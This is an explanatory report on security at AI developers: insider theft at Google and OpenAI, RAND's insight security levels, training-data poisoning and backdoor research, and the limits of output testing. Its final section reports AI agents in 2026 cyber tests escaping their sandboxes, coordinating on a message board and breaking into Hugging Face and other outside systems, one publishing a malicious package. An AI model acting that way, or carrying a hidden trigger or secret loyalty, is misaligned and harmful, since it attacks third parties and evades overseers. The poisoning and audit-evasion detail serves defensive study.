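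The first indictment of Ding, announced in the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, had four counts of trade-secret theft. The final version had seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, for which prosecutors also had to show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The jury convicted him on all fourteen. In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended this between May 2022 and April 2023, when he was copying the files, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. In late 2023, after that period, Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and offered to help China build world-class computing infrastructure, as The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing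 AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) reports.

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months, and called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US also sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The conviction that stands is for stealing from Google, and no court has upheld the claim that he did it for China.

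### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder in an executive conference room, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The room hosted leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, and only executives and their assistants could book it. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026) reports that the recorder's main component sells for $24 on Amazon.

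Alfozan had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025 and, according to prosecutors, was not authorized to enter that room, but he did have the ordinary staff tools. Prosecutors allege that he used one of these tools to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and "leadership and exec" locations (Kanchwala, 2026, *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*). A chatbot account linked to his wife also received requests for help building a continuous recorder and encrypting its memory card. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times, reports that he repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI productivity tool, about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company.

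A routine check on 30 September turned up the device. OpenAI says it then used its own AI to work out who had planted the device, and it put a camera in the room. On 5 October the camera recorded Alfozan apparently looking behind the television. A caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* describes footage from that day as showing him planting a recorder. According to the complaint, no footage shows him installing the first device. Also on 5 October, staff found his unattended bag containing his wallet, his ID and a second recorder. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Saudi Arabia on a one-way ticket.

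OpenAI estimated that the recorder had been in place since about 28 September, two days at most before the company found it, but later evidence suggests a longer period. In November, prosecutors told the court they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September. According to the Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, prosecutors said he had sorted the recordings by date and content, had AI-made transcripts of some, and appeared to have uploaded at least a few to Dropbox. His phone held a photograph of a confidential term sheet for a partnership with another company. OpenAI recovered no files from the card in the device it found, but prosecutors say Alfozan made the recordings with that device, according to Antena 3. If they are right, he was using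 it well before 28 September, and the eavesdropping went unnoticed for about three weeks.

Alfozan faces one charge, described in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) as using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. It carries up to five years in prison. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* notes that the indictment of 27 October did not add charges of trade-secret theft or espionage. Prosecutors say the meetings involved "what may be trade secrets" and that Alfozan was in frequent contact with people connected to the Saudi government. In a filing quoted in AFP's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, they wrote that his motive may have been to enrich himself, help a foreign government, or both.

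Alfozan's lawyers describe him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. They say he used the electronics that agents found in his home to monitor heat, water and the cat's litter box, according to Metz and Mekelburg in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. On 20 November they asked for his release, arguing that prosecutors had admitted to finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which draws on CNBC's coverage. Prosecutors described the recordings to the court on 23 November. The recordings, if genuine, are strong evidence for the interception charge, but they do not show whom he made them for. A magistrate judge granted release on a $1 million bond on 24 November, and prosecutors moved to revoke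 it the next day.

Chhabria is also the judge in this case. Earlier in November he questioned whether Alfozan should stay in jail unless the government disclosed evidence that might support a more serious charge. After his ruling on Ding, prosecutors know that contacts with a foreign government will not be enough for an espionage conviction. They would have to show what Alfozan intended while he was recording.

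### Why know-how is harder to guard than weights

After the arrest, OpenAI said it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The statement did not cover conversations in meetings, which a microphone can record.

Limiting how fast data can leave is the most effective defence for model weights, but it does almost nothing to protect know-how. Antena 3 puts Alfozan's recordings at more than 160 hours. At 150 words a minute, a transcript would be about 1.4 million words, or 9 megabytes of plain text. A limit of 1 gigabyte a day would delay the theft of a large model for years, but the transcript could leave in about twelve minutes. Ding's 2,000 pages would take about nine minutes, assuming plain text and 500 words a page. Often the valuable part is a single sentence, for example that a rival spent heavily on a method that failed.

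Know-how is also spread out. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to its study of weights, finds it in code, documents, chat tools, developers' hard drives and people's heads. In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the intruder reached only channels on Slack, a workplace chat service, that were open to the whole company. That account is reassuring about the rest of the network, but it also means that staff had been discussing GPT-4 where every colleague could read it.

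Employees give away know-how in casual conversation and conference talks, or by letting someone see a screen. The experts RAND consulted rated spying through people as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs. Researchers who leave also keep what they remember, even after the developer takes back their laptops.

According to RAND, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a year of progress reduces the computing power needed by a factor of 2.8, and two years by a factor of eight. A competitor who learned everything a leader had discovered in the past two years could therefore train an equally good model with an eighth of the computing power it would otherwise need. This probably overstates the gain from most real thefts, because many of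 the improvements came from published research, a thief rarely gets everything, and rivals discover some of the same things on their own.

### RAND's five insight levels

The insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, use the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. A developer first protects the weights to a suitable level and then adds measures for the know-how. The two levels can differ. In RAND's example, a company keeps its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

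The main method is compartmentalization, which means dividing information, people and systems so that each employee sees only what they need. It begins at ISL2 and gets stricter at each level. The measures in the table are RAND's, but the last column is an inference about what they would mean in practice.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Measures | What a researcher would probably notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
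| ISL1 | Amateur | Security fundamentals | Very little beyond a stricter login |
| ISL2 | Professional opportunist | Good industry practice, first compartments | She has to ask before opening some other teams' work |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Formal classification of data, insider-threat programme, divided networks, checks on suppliers | She labels what she writes, can't browse unrelated projects, and may have to explain a large download |
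| ISL4 and ISL5 | State operations, with top-priority ones at ISL5 | Isolated and shielded rooms, vetting to government standards, limits on travel and communication | She works in a closed room, needs permission for a conference, and may never learn the whole of the method she is helping to build |

RAND thinks developers could probably start on the first three levels now, and that even ISL3 wouldn't fundamentally change how a company works. The upper two levels would, and they might need the government's help. RAND expects them to hurt productivity more than the equivalent levels for protecting weights do. Researchers would find it hard to work without talking to each other, whereas most don't need to copy the weights.

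Ding and Alfozan were both insiders, and ISL3 is the level that should stop people in their position. It would have had a good chance of stopping Ding, who uploaded hundreds of files over nearly a year. An insider-threat programme ought to notice that, although he had a right to read at least some of the files. The level needed to stop Alfozan's hidden recorder is less clear. ISL3 is the relevant level if he acted alone, but OpenAI would have needed ISL4 or higher if a state was directing him, which prosecutors have not charged. Even a shielded room only stops a recorder from transmitting, so someone can still carry the memory card out unless guards search everyone who leaves.

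### Years of warnings at OpenAI

Some OpenAI employees had expected something like this. In a November 2026 Reuters investigation carried by NDTV, five people familiar with the company's practices said staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, including with top executives and the board. Some staff came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. In 2023 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members after that year's break-in.

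The most specific complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. For years the repository's complexity may have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search through it. Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including its test environments. Employees often modified these tools, and nobody consistently checked the changes.

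OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, replied that the company is among the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protecting itself from insiders, criminals and states. She said its recent actions showed the security programme "doing its job". OpenAI added that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, that the shared repository contains no weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. The reply narrows the employees' complaint but does not contradict their account of the past.

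Former employees who talk to reporters anonymously may have grievances, and five people are a small sample of a large company, but there is some outside evidence for their account. The security firm Hacktron AI said that three of its researchers used an Anthropic model in July 2026 to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached internal systems including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps against similar attacks. This suggests that the employees' main claim was about right for the summer of 2026: outsiders could get at sensitive information relatively easily.

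In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had started dividing sensitive projects into "tents". While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff could discuss the project in shared office space only with colleagues who had been admitted to it. The company also blocked unapproved outbound internet connections, kept some technology on offline computers, and introduced fingerprint checks for parts of its offices. In August 2026, according to one of Reuters' sources, the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure. After Reuters asked for comment on its investigation, OpenAI announced a further "internal security sprint".

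These measures would have offered only limited protection against a hidden recorder. Members of a tent can speak freely once the door is closed, which is when a microphone in the room is most useful. Blocking connections on OpenAI's network does not stop someone from uploading recordings to Dropbox from a personal computer at home. Fingerprint checks would help if they covered the door to the room. It is not publicly known whether this room had a fingerprint check, but it had no camera until after the recorder was found. The measures make more sense against a thief like Ding, who moved files over the company's network, although a developer that also sells cloud storage would have to block personal accounts on its own service.

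### What compartments cost

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, thinks competition explains the lack of security. He wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even against the country's greatest adversaries. AI research often goes faster when researchers can overhear each other and read each other's code. Someone who hears that a colleague's trick worked on another model can try it the same afternoon. If work is strictly compartmentalized, she may not know the trick exists, and two teams may spend weeks on the same mistake. OpenAI and Anthropic have also used a fairly open culture to attract researchers, many of whom come from universities and are used to discussing their work.

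Secrecy can also hinder safety work. Safety researchers need access to many compartments because they have to examine how other teams train and use models. When Anthropic accidentally trained models against their own written reasoning, the mistake was in the training process, and a colleague without access to that process would have had little chance of finding it. Whistleblower protection is of little use to employees who never see the problem. A developer could give a few safety staff access to every compartment, but they would then be the most valuable people in the company to bribe or threaten. That still seems better than keeping them out, because read-only access is enough for most checks and the company can log what a small group reads much more closely than it can watch everyone.

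The Justice Department began both its headlines with the nationality of the person arrested, "Saudi National Arrested" and "Chinese National Residing in California Arrested". The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, spoke of "foreign threats" in commenting on Alfozan's arrest, although the complaint does not allege spying. One of Alfozan's lawyers has asked people not to make assumptions because his client is Saudi. A developer under pressure from Washington could easily conclude that the safe approach to vetting is to hire fewer foreigners, or to keep those it has away from important work.

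Excluding employees from certain countries would be unfair, and it would also be a poor filter. If a developer has 1,000 employees from countries it worries about and two are thieves, excluding them all stops the two but loses 998 honest people, some of whom will take what they know to competitors, perhaps in those same countries. It also wouldn't stop a citizen who steals because he needs money. Citizenship is not a reliable test either. Ding and Alfozan were both permanent residents who had lived in the US for more than a decade, and Alfozan had a naturalization interview scheduled for 6 November. If he had stayed out of trouble for a few more months, a citizens-only rule might have admitted him. US law also generally forbids employers to choose staff by national origin, with narrow exceptions for national security.

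A developer would do better to look at what people do and apply the same rules to everyone. Ding worked for two outside companies without telling his employer. Alfozan's online profile listed him as a venture partner at an investment firm in Riyadh. That is not a crime, but a company that asks all its staff about outside business interests would have had a reason to talk to him, wherever he came from. His alleged questions to the staff AI tool are a stronger sign. OpenAI evidently had records of them, because prosecutors quote them, but a physical check of the room exposed the recorder. A system that flagged an engineer's repeated questions about where executives meet might have worked sooner. It would also flag some people with innocent reasons for asking, so someone with good judgment would have to review the alerts.

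How far it is worth restricting access depends on how valuable the secrets are and how long they stay secret. If a method gives a company an eight-month lead and rivals will find it in six months anyway, keeping it from half the research staff probably does more harm than good. If a method halves the cost of training and nobody else is close to finding it, a small compartment looks worthwhile. It therefore makes little sense to apply one level to everything. Using ISL3 for most research and tighter compartments for a few projects, with named safety staff inside each, would slow research somewhat but still let colleagues check each other's work.

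### What testing the models would have shown

Testing Google's or OpenAI's released models would not have revealed either case, because neither changed how the models behaved. Tests can't reveal stolen weights for the same reason. Somebody recorded OpenAI's meetings in September 2026, and a government tester could have spent that whole month measuring what a released OpenAI model can do without finding out.

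A tester could have checked whether a chatbot would help build a hidden recorder. But most of the alleged requests, such as how to encrypt a memory card, are harmless on their own, and a model that refused them would frustrate many hobbyists. Testing the staff AI tool is more promising. A tester could log in as an ordinary engineer, ask where the executives are meeting and what they will discuss with a foreign ministry, and see how much the tool reveals. That would test the permissions around an internal system, and only someone inside the company, or an auditor it had let in, could do it.

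## Tampering with a model during training

Ding copied Google's files without changing them. An engineer who can edit the code or data behind a model could instead alter them, and the developer itself would then train, test and sell the altered model. That would break the model's integrity, and people might use it for years without knowing it had been altered.

*AI Integrity* separates two aims an attacker might have: sabotage, which makes a model worse (for example, less capable or more expensive to run), and subversion, which gives it hidden behaviour that serves the attacker. A developer will probably notice serious sabotage because it constantly measures its models' performance, but predicting the damage is harder. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that the harm from randomly corrupted text depends on both the size of the model and how far training has got,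 so a small trial run may be a poor guide to a large one.

### Backdoors and secret loyalties

The simplest form of subversion is a backdoor, which stays hidden until the model encounters its trigger. The trigger can be a rare string of characters or a sign that the model is working in a particular place. *AI Integrity* gives the example of a coding model that writes subtly flawed software when it recognises an American project. An attacker could also make the backdoor harder to detect by requiring two signs at once, such as American code and a certain company's name, since the developer's own tests are unlikely to contain both.

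A model with a secret loyalty is disposed to covertly serve the interests of a particular person or organisation. The strongest form needs no trigger, because the model works out how to help that person or organisation in any situation. *AI Integrity* considers this form the most severe long-term threat but doubts that current models are capable of it.

Researchers have already built a weaker version in the laboratory. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) retrained three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5 to encourage extreme acts that would help one politician, but only if the user already held extreme views. The models encouraged such acts in about 70% of test conversations with both that politician and a user with extreme views. The rate was at most 2.5% when the user did not hold extreme views, and at most 1% when the conversation was about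 a different politician. On ordinary requests, the retrained models behaved almost exactly like the originals.

*AI Integrity* argues that states are the most likely attackers and that criminals are unlikely ones, since tampering offers little profit. It also identifies executives as a risk. A chief executive who wanted a model loyal to himself could override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need, so a security programme that reports to him may not stop him.

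### Where an alteration can enter

The table draws on *AI Integrity* and on the sabotage routes that Delaney and colleagues list. The last column is partly inference.

| What the attacker alters | Who can reach it | Why it may go unnoticed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public data | Anyone who can post on the web | Nobody reads trillions of words |
| Bought data | The supplier's staff, and anyone who breaks into the supplier | The developer may see only the finished examples |
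| Training code | Staff who may edit it, hijacked accounts, makers of outside software | A malicious change can look like an ordinary bug |
| Data written by models | Whoever controls or has altered the model that writes it | The harmful pattern may not be visible in the text |
| Graders | Staff who build them, or a model that does the grading | The practice tasks look fine and only the rewards are wrong |
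| Finished weights | Anyone who can replace the file | The substitute can behave normally in tests |

Tampering can also spread through training data written by another model. *AI Integrity* describes research on "subliminal learning", in which one model picks up a trait by training on text from a model that has it, even though the text has nothing to do with the trait. This works only if both models descend from the same base model, which is often the case inside a developer, where one generation of a model writes training data for the next.

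Public data is the easiest for an attacker to reach but the hardest to control, because the attacker can't know which pages a developer will collect and keep. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the odds for text posted in the comments under web pages, using simulated posts to avoid harming real sites. About 3.4% of pages had comment sections, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the usual quality filters. Together, these rates mean that about 0.13% of attempts would succeed. An attacker who wanted 250 documents in the final data would have to try about 190,000 pages, which would be a lot of work by hand but is manageable with a program. The paper also rules out online advertisements as a route, because most of their content never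 reaches the extracted text.

One case outside the laboratory fits this pattern. *AI Integrity* reports that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories, that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and that users could then get past R1's refusals in 2025. The evidence is an account that the researcher helped write, so it may overstate how well the attack worked.

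The break-in at Mercor, which began with tampered software, shows how an attacker could reach training data that AI developers buy. Reports describe stolen data, but an intruder with the same access might instead have changed some training examples before delivery, which the developers would have had much less reason to notice.

### The 250-document experiment

A 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, the British government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, tested whether an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. Researchers had long assumed so, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more data.

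In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

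The planted behaviour was deliberately harmless. The model was meant to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The team measured this with perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger already meant visibly broken text.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the training text, the largest model would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

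Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned a later stage of training. They taught an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The result is strong evidence against the fixed-share assumption but weaker evidence about the models that people use. Gibberish is easy to teach and notice. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, while frontier models have hundreds of billions or more. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. Anthropic says in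 its summary that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. *AI Integrity* goes further, taking the experiment to suggest that a few samples can poison a model of any size.

### Later experiments

An October 2026 experiment tested a more dangerous behaviour, downloading and running a program of the attacker's choice, and included the later stages of training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the text in the first stage and kept three later stages clean.

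The backdoor survived. One trigger was a file path containing the developer's name, which could appear in a user's request without the attacker's help. It worked on the largest model at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, and in about half of single attempts. With 32 attempts, it worked at least once on 51.9% of prompts for the middle-sized model and 13.1% for the smallest. These figures are averages of three training runs that differed widely, ranging from 24% to 84% for the middle-sized model. Another trigger, a rare string of characters, worked much less well, at 10.5% for the largest model.

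With only 250 documents, however, the attack failed completely in all five runs. These documents were shorter than those in the 2025 experiment, around 200 tokens each against 1,680, so the comparison is not quite fair. But 2,500 of them contain about as much text as the earlier 250, and they still produced the behaviour on fewer than 2% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. The figure of 250 documents therefore doesn't apply to a harmful action that has to survive clean training, at least in small models. The attack that worked at 0.1% needed roughly 500,000 documents.

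*SilentCall* (2026) found a similar threshold in later-stage training. In 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common from about 1,000. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. But when there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, the backdoor usually stayed inactive without its trigger.

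Nobody can yet extend these results to a production model with confidence, because they conflict on how model size affects the attack. Hu and colleagues found that the attack got stronger as models grew. Graf and colleagues, who planted a mild preference for one company over another, found that it got weaker with size after instruction training. Their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Both findings may be right, since the two teams planted different behaviour and measured it differently.

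### Why testing outputs can't certify a model

If a random test prompt contains the trigger with probability p, n independent tests will all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of finding it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of test prompts with the trigger | Chance that a million tests include it | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | Almost 100% | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 63% | 3 million |
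| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 3 billion |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0001% | 3 trillion |

A frontier developer could afford 3 billion tests, which would cost $15 million at half a cent each. But an attacker can make the trigger 17,576 times rarer by adding three random letters to it. That raises the cost of testing to over $260 billion, so the defender can't keep up by buying more tests.

The formula also overstates the tester's chance of detection, because it assumes that the model always acts on the trigger and that somebody notices when it does. If the model acts only half the time, the tester needs about twice as many tests. Gibberish is easy to notice, but a small flaw in otherwise good code looks like the mistakes that models make anyway.

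If a million random tests find no bad behaviour, the tester can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than 3 of every million prompts of that kind. This is useful for accidental faults, although a service that answers a billion such prompts a day could still fail about 3,000 times a day. But an attacker who knows the trigger can cause the behaviour deliberately, however rarely it would occur by chance.

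Testers can try suspicious strings or question the model about its aims instead of guessing at random. Lamerton and Roger let auditors try this on their disloyal models. The auditors used five techniques, including asking direct questions and starting the model's reply with the first words of a confession. They found nothing when they knew only that a secret loyalty might exist, or when they knew what triggered it but not whom it served. When they knew the name of the politician it served, the highest success rate for any technique on any model was 17%.

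Each of those percentages rests on 30 responses, so a true rate of about 10% could still produce a single zero. But the result was zero for all five techniques on all seven altered models. Even when the auditors knew both the politician and the condition, an automated tool brought out loyal behaviour in 40% of its audits of the smallest altered model, and loyal-looking behaviour in 70% of its audits of the same model before it was altered.

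Output tests are better at finding changes that affect every conversation. According to *AI Integrity*, they should catch a general political slant fairly easily, because a tester can ask about politics as often as they like. A government tester who sees only a model's answers can therefore rule out crude tampering, but not tampering that appears only in response to a well-chosen trigger.

### Looking inside the model and its records

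If a backdoor leaves a recognisable pattern in a model's internal signals, examining those signals may reveal it without the inspector having to guess the exact trigger.

Researchers have had some success finding backdoors and hidden objectives in test models. Lamerton and Roger cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which simple statistical probes of a model's internal signals detected backdoors that other researchers had planted. They also cite an exercise by Marks and colleagues in which one team hid an objective in a model and others looked for it. Methods that break the internal signals into simpler parts could recover the objective, while direct questioning failed. It is an open question whether the probes would work on a model whose maker had trained it to resist them. *AI Integrity* adds that fully inspecting a model with trillions of parameters would be very expensive.

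Another advantage of training records is that they are finite, so a developer can run a program over every document it trained on, whereas nobody can try every possible prompt. Lamerton and Roger asked an AI model to rate 100 random conversations from each training set for how concerning they looked. It picked out poisoned examples even where these made up about 3% of the data, although less precisely as the share fell. A sample of 100 was enough at that share because it has a 96% chance of containing at least one poisoned example. It would almost certainly miss 250 poisoned documents in a web-sized collection, so the auditor would have to check every document.

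Checking every document would produce many false alarms. Suppose the 13-billion-parameter model in the 2025 experiment had trained on 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. A filter that wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would flag about 260,000 clean documents, along with at most 250 poisoned ones. The developer could discard everything flagged, and losing that much web text would matter little unless the filter mostly removed one useful subject, such as computer security.

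*AI Integrity* points out that an attacker can overcome a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned documents by planting a thousand times as many. For the gibberish attack, that means 250,000 documents, still about 0.0004% of the text for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. This assessment is too pessimistic, because at the survival rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, the attacker would have to post comments on about 190 million pages instead of 190,000, and somebody would probably notice.

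The better argument against relying on filters is that some poisoned data looks harmless. *AI Integrity* cites an attack called Phantom Transfer that got past an AI judge even after researchers gave the judge an exact description of the attack. It cites another in which the model infers both the trigger and the harmful behaviour from individually harmless examples, though neither appears in the training data.

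Anthropic nevertheless calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the documents first and the defender can study the data and the model afterwards. This holds for outsiders, but an insider who can read the filters and test poisoned documents against them before planting any avoids much of this disadvantage.

### Records, signatures and second approvals

Most of the defences in *AI Integrity* try to stop unauthorized changes, or at least leave evidence of them. The most basic are provenance records, which list the address and date of web text, the model that wrote any model-written text, and every filter and edit applied to the data since. If someone later finds a poisoned document, the developer can use these records to work out which models trained on it and go back to a clean copy, but the records don't stop the attack itself.

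Records of the training itself take much more storage. Ideally an auditor would have a snapshot of the model after every step, with the data used in that step. For a model with a trillion parameters, each snapshot of the weights is 2 terabytes, so the weights alone would fill 200 petabytes over 100,000 steps. Keeping occasional snapshots and rerunning the steps between them would take less, but this works only if the rerun gives the same result, and large training runs currently don't repeat exactly. *AI Integrity* treats both problems as unsolved.

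Signatures take few resources by comparison. A program computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and an authorized person signs it. The developer can then check that the weights it is running for customers are the ones it approved, which would reveal a swapped model. The same method protects stored data and code. But a signature shows only that a file hasn't changed since it was signed, so a model that was poisoned in training still passes the check. During training, the developer has no fixed version of the weights to compare against, because training is supposed to change them.

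Two-person approval covers the period before the signature. *AI Integrity* recommends it for changes to datasets, updates to the filters and every release. If a company made 200 such changes a day and each review took 15 minutes, it would need six or seven full-time reviewers. A large developer can pay for that. The delays are probably a bigger burden, since researchers would have to find a colleague before starting an experiment. Tired reviewers may also approve changes without reading them. The rule also has to apply to executives, or it won't stop the insiders with the most power.

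Insider programmes add vetting and monitoring of staff, which reduce trust and openness, as compartments also do. For bought data, *AI Integrity* recommends closer scrutiny but says suppliers don't yet have a good way to prove their data is clean. It also suggests planting known bad samples to see whether the filters catch them, which takes almost no resources and which a developer could start this week. Many of the other measures, *AI Integrity* says, slow work down enough to discourage companies from adopting them.

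Since none of this gives certainty, developers can also limit what an altered model can do. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in isolated environments and asking a person to confirm risky commands. *SilentCall* reports a detector that caught every backdoored action in its own test set and wrongly flagged 1.73% of harmless ones, with an average delay of half a second. A company whose agents took a million actions a day would get about 17,000 false alarms, too many for people to review but perhaps acceptable if the agent can try another way.

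*AI Integrity* proposes that the US government organise attacks to test whether the controls work. Intelligence agency teams would try to break into a developer's training systems, and specialist firms would try to poison a replica of its training process. They would use a replica because an attack on the real process could ruin a run worth millions. These attacks would reveal weaknesses that no test of the finished model could. The approach would work less well for poison planted on the public web, which has to survive every stage from collection to release, and *AI Integrity* leaves open how anyone could rehearse that.

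## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

Developers build most of their defences against human attackers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) each found that AI agents in their own tests had attacked or deceived outsiders who had no part in the tests. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, that works through many steps without a person approving each one.

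OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI were all measuring how well models can break into computers. For such tests they switch off the filters that normally block hacking, because testing a filtered model shows little about what an unfiltered one can do. The test environment then has to prevent the agent from doing harm. OpenAI and Anthropic wrongly believed that their agents had no open connection to the internet, while UK AISI had connected its agents on purpose.

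### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and had inferred that Hugging Face might store solutions or other useful material. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took credentials, some private data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from that weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

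OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone in its own sandbox, an isolated computer environment with no direct internet access. METR, which investigated with the research group Redwood Research, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used and the company never intended to release. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards.

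OpenAI's monitoring did raise alerts. On 8 May an agent in a training run tried to reach the internet and failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and at about that time a team inside OpenAI saw some of this activity. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, which the on-call staff traced to an ExploitGym run and advised that nobody needed to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed an internal service, and the next day responders discovered that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired the weaknesses it had found, and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

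Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. It contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, another alert led OpenAI's staff to files the agents had left behind, which contained Hugging Face credentials. By the time OpenAI passed these on, Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in response to the attack. OpenAI publicly identified its own models as responsible on 21 July.

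Nearly eight weeks passed between the first unauthorized internet access that a team at OpenAI saw and the day the company contained the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the warnings as missed or not acted on. OpenAI accepts that some could have led to an earlier response, but says the leaders responsible for security incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance in early July. People and software inside the company had detected the problem several times, but the information didn't reach anyone who would stop the tests.

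OpenAI says the attack did not affect its customer data, but Hugging Face was not the only outside organisation involved. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and that one agent hacked an Australian government website in June.

### Anthropic's old test runs

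Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 completed cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. The earliest dated from April, so whatever monitoring was in place had not alerted anyone at Anthropic for about three months. Of the affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach, two had not noticed the intrusion until Anthropic told them.

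In one case, a model completed its exercise by publishing a malicious software package that anybody could download. Computers outside the test then downloaded and ran it. Anadolu Agency reported that 15 computers did so, and that the models in the three cases were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model.

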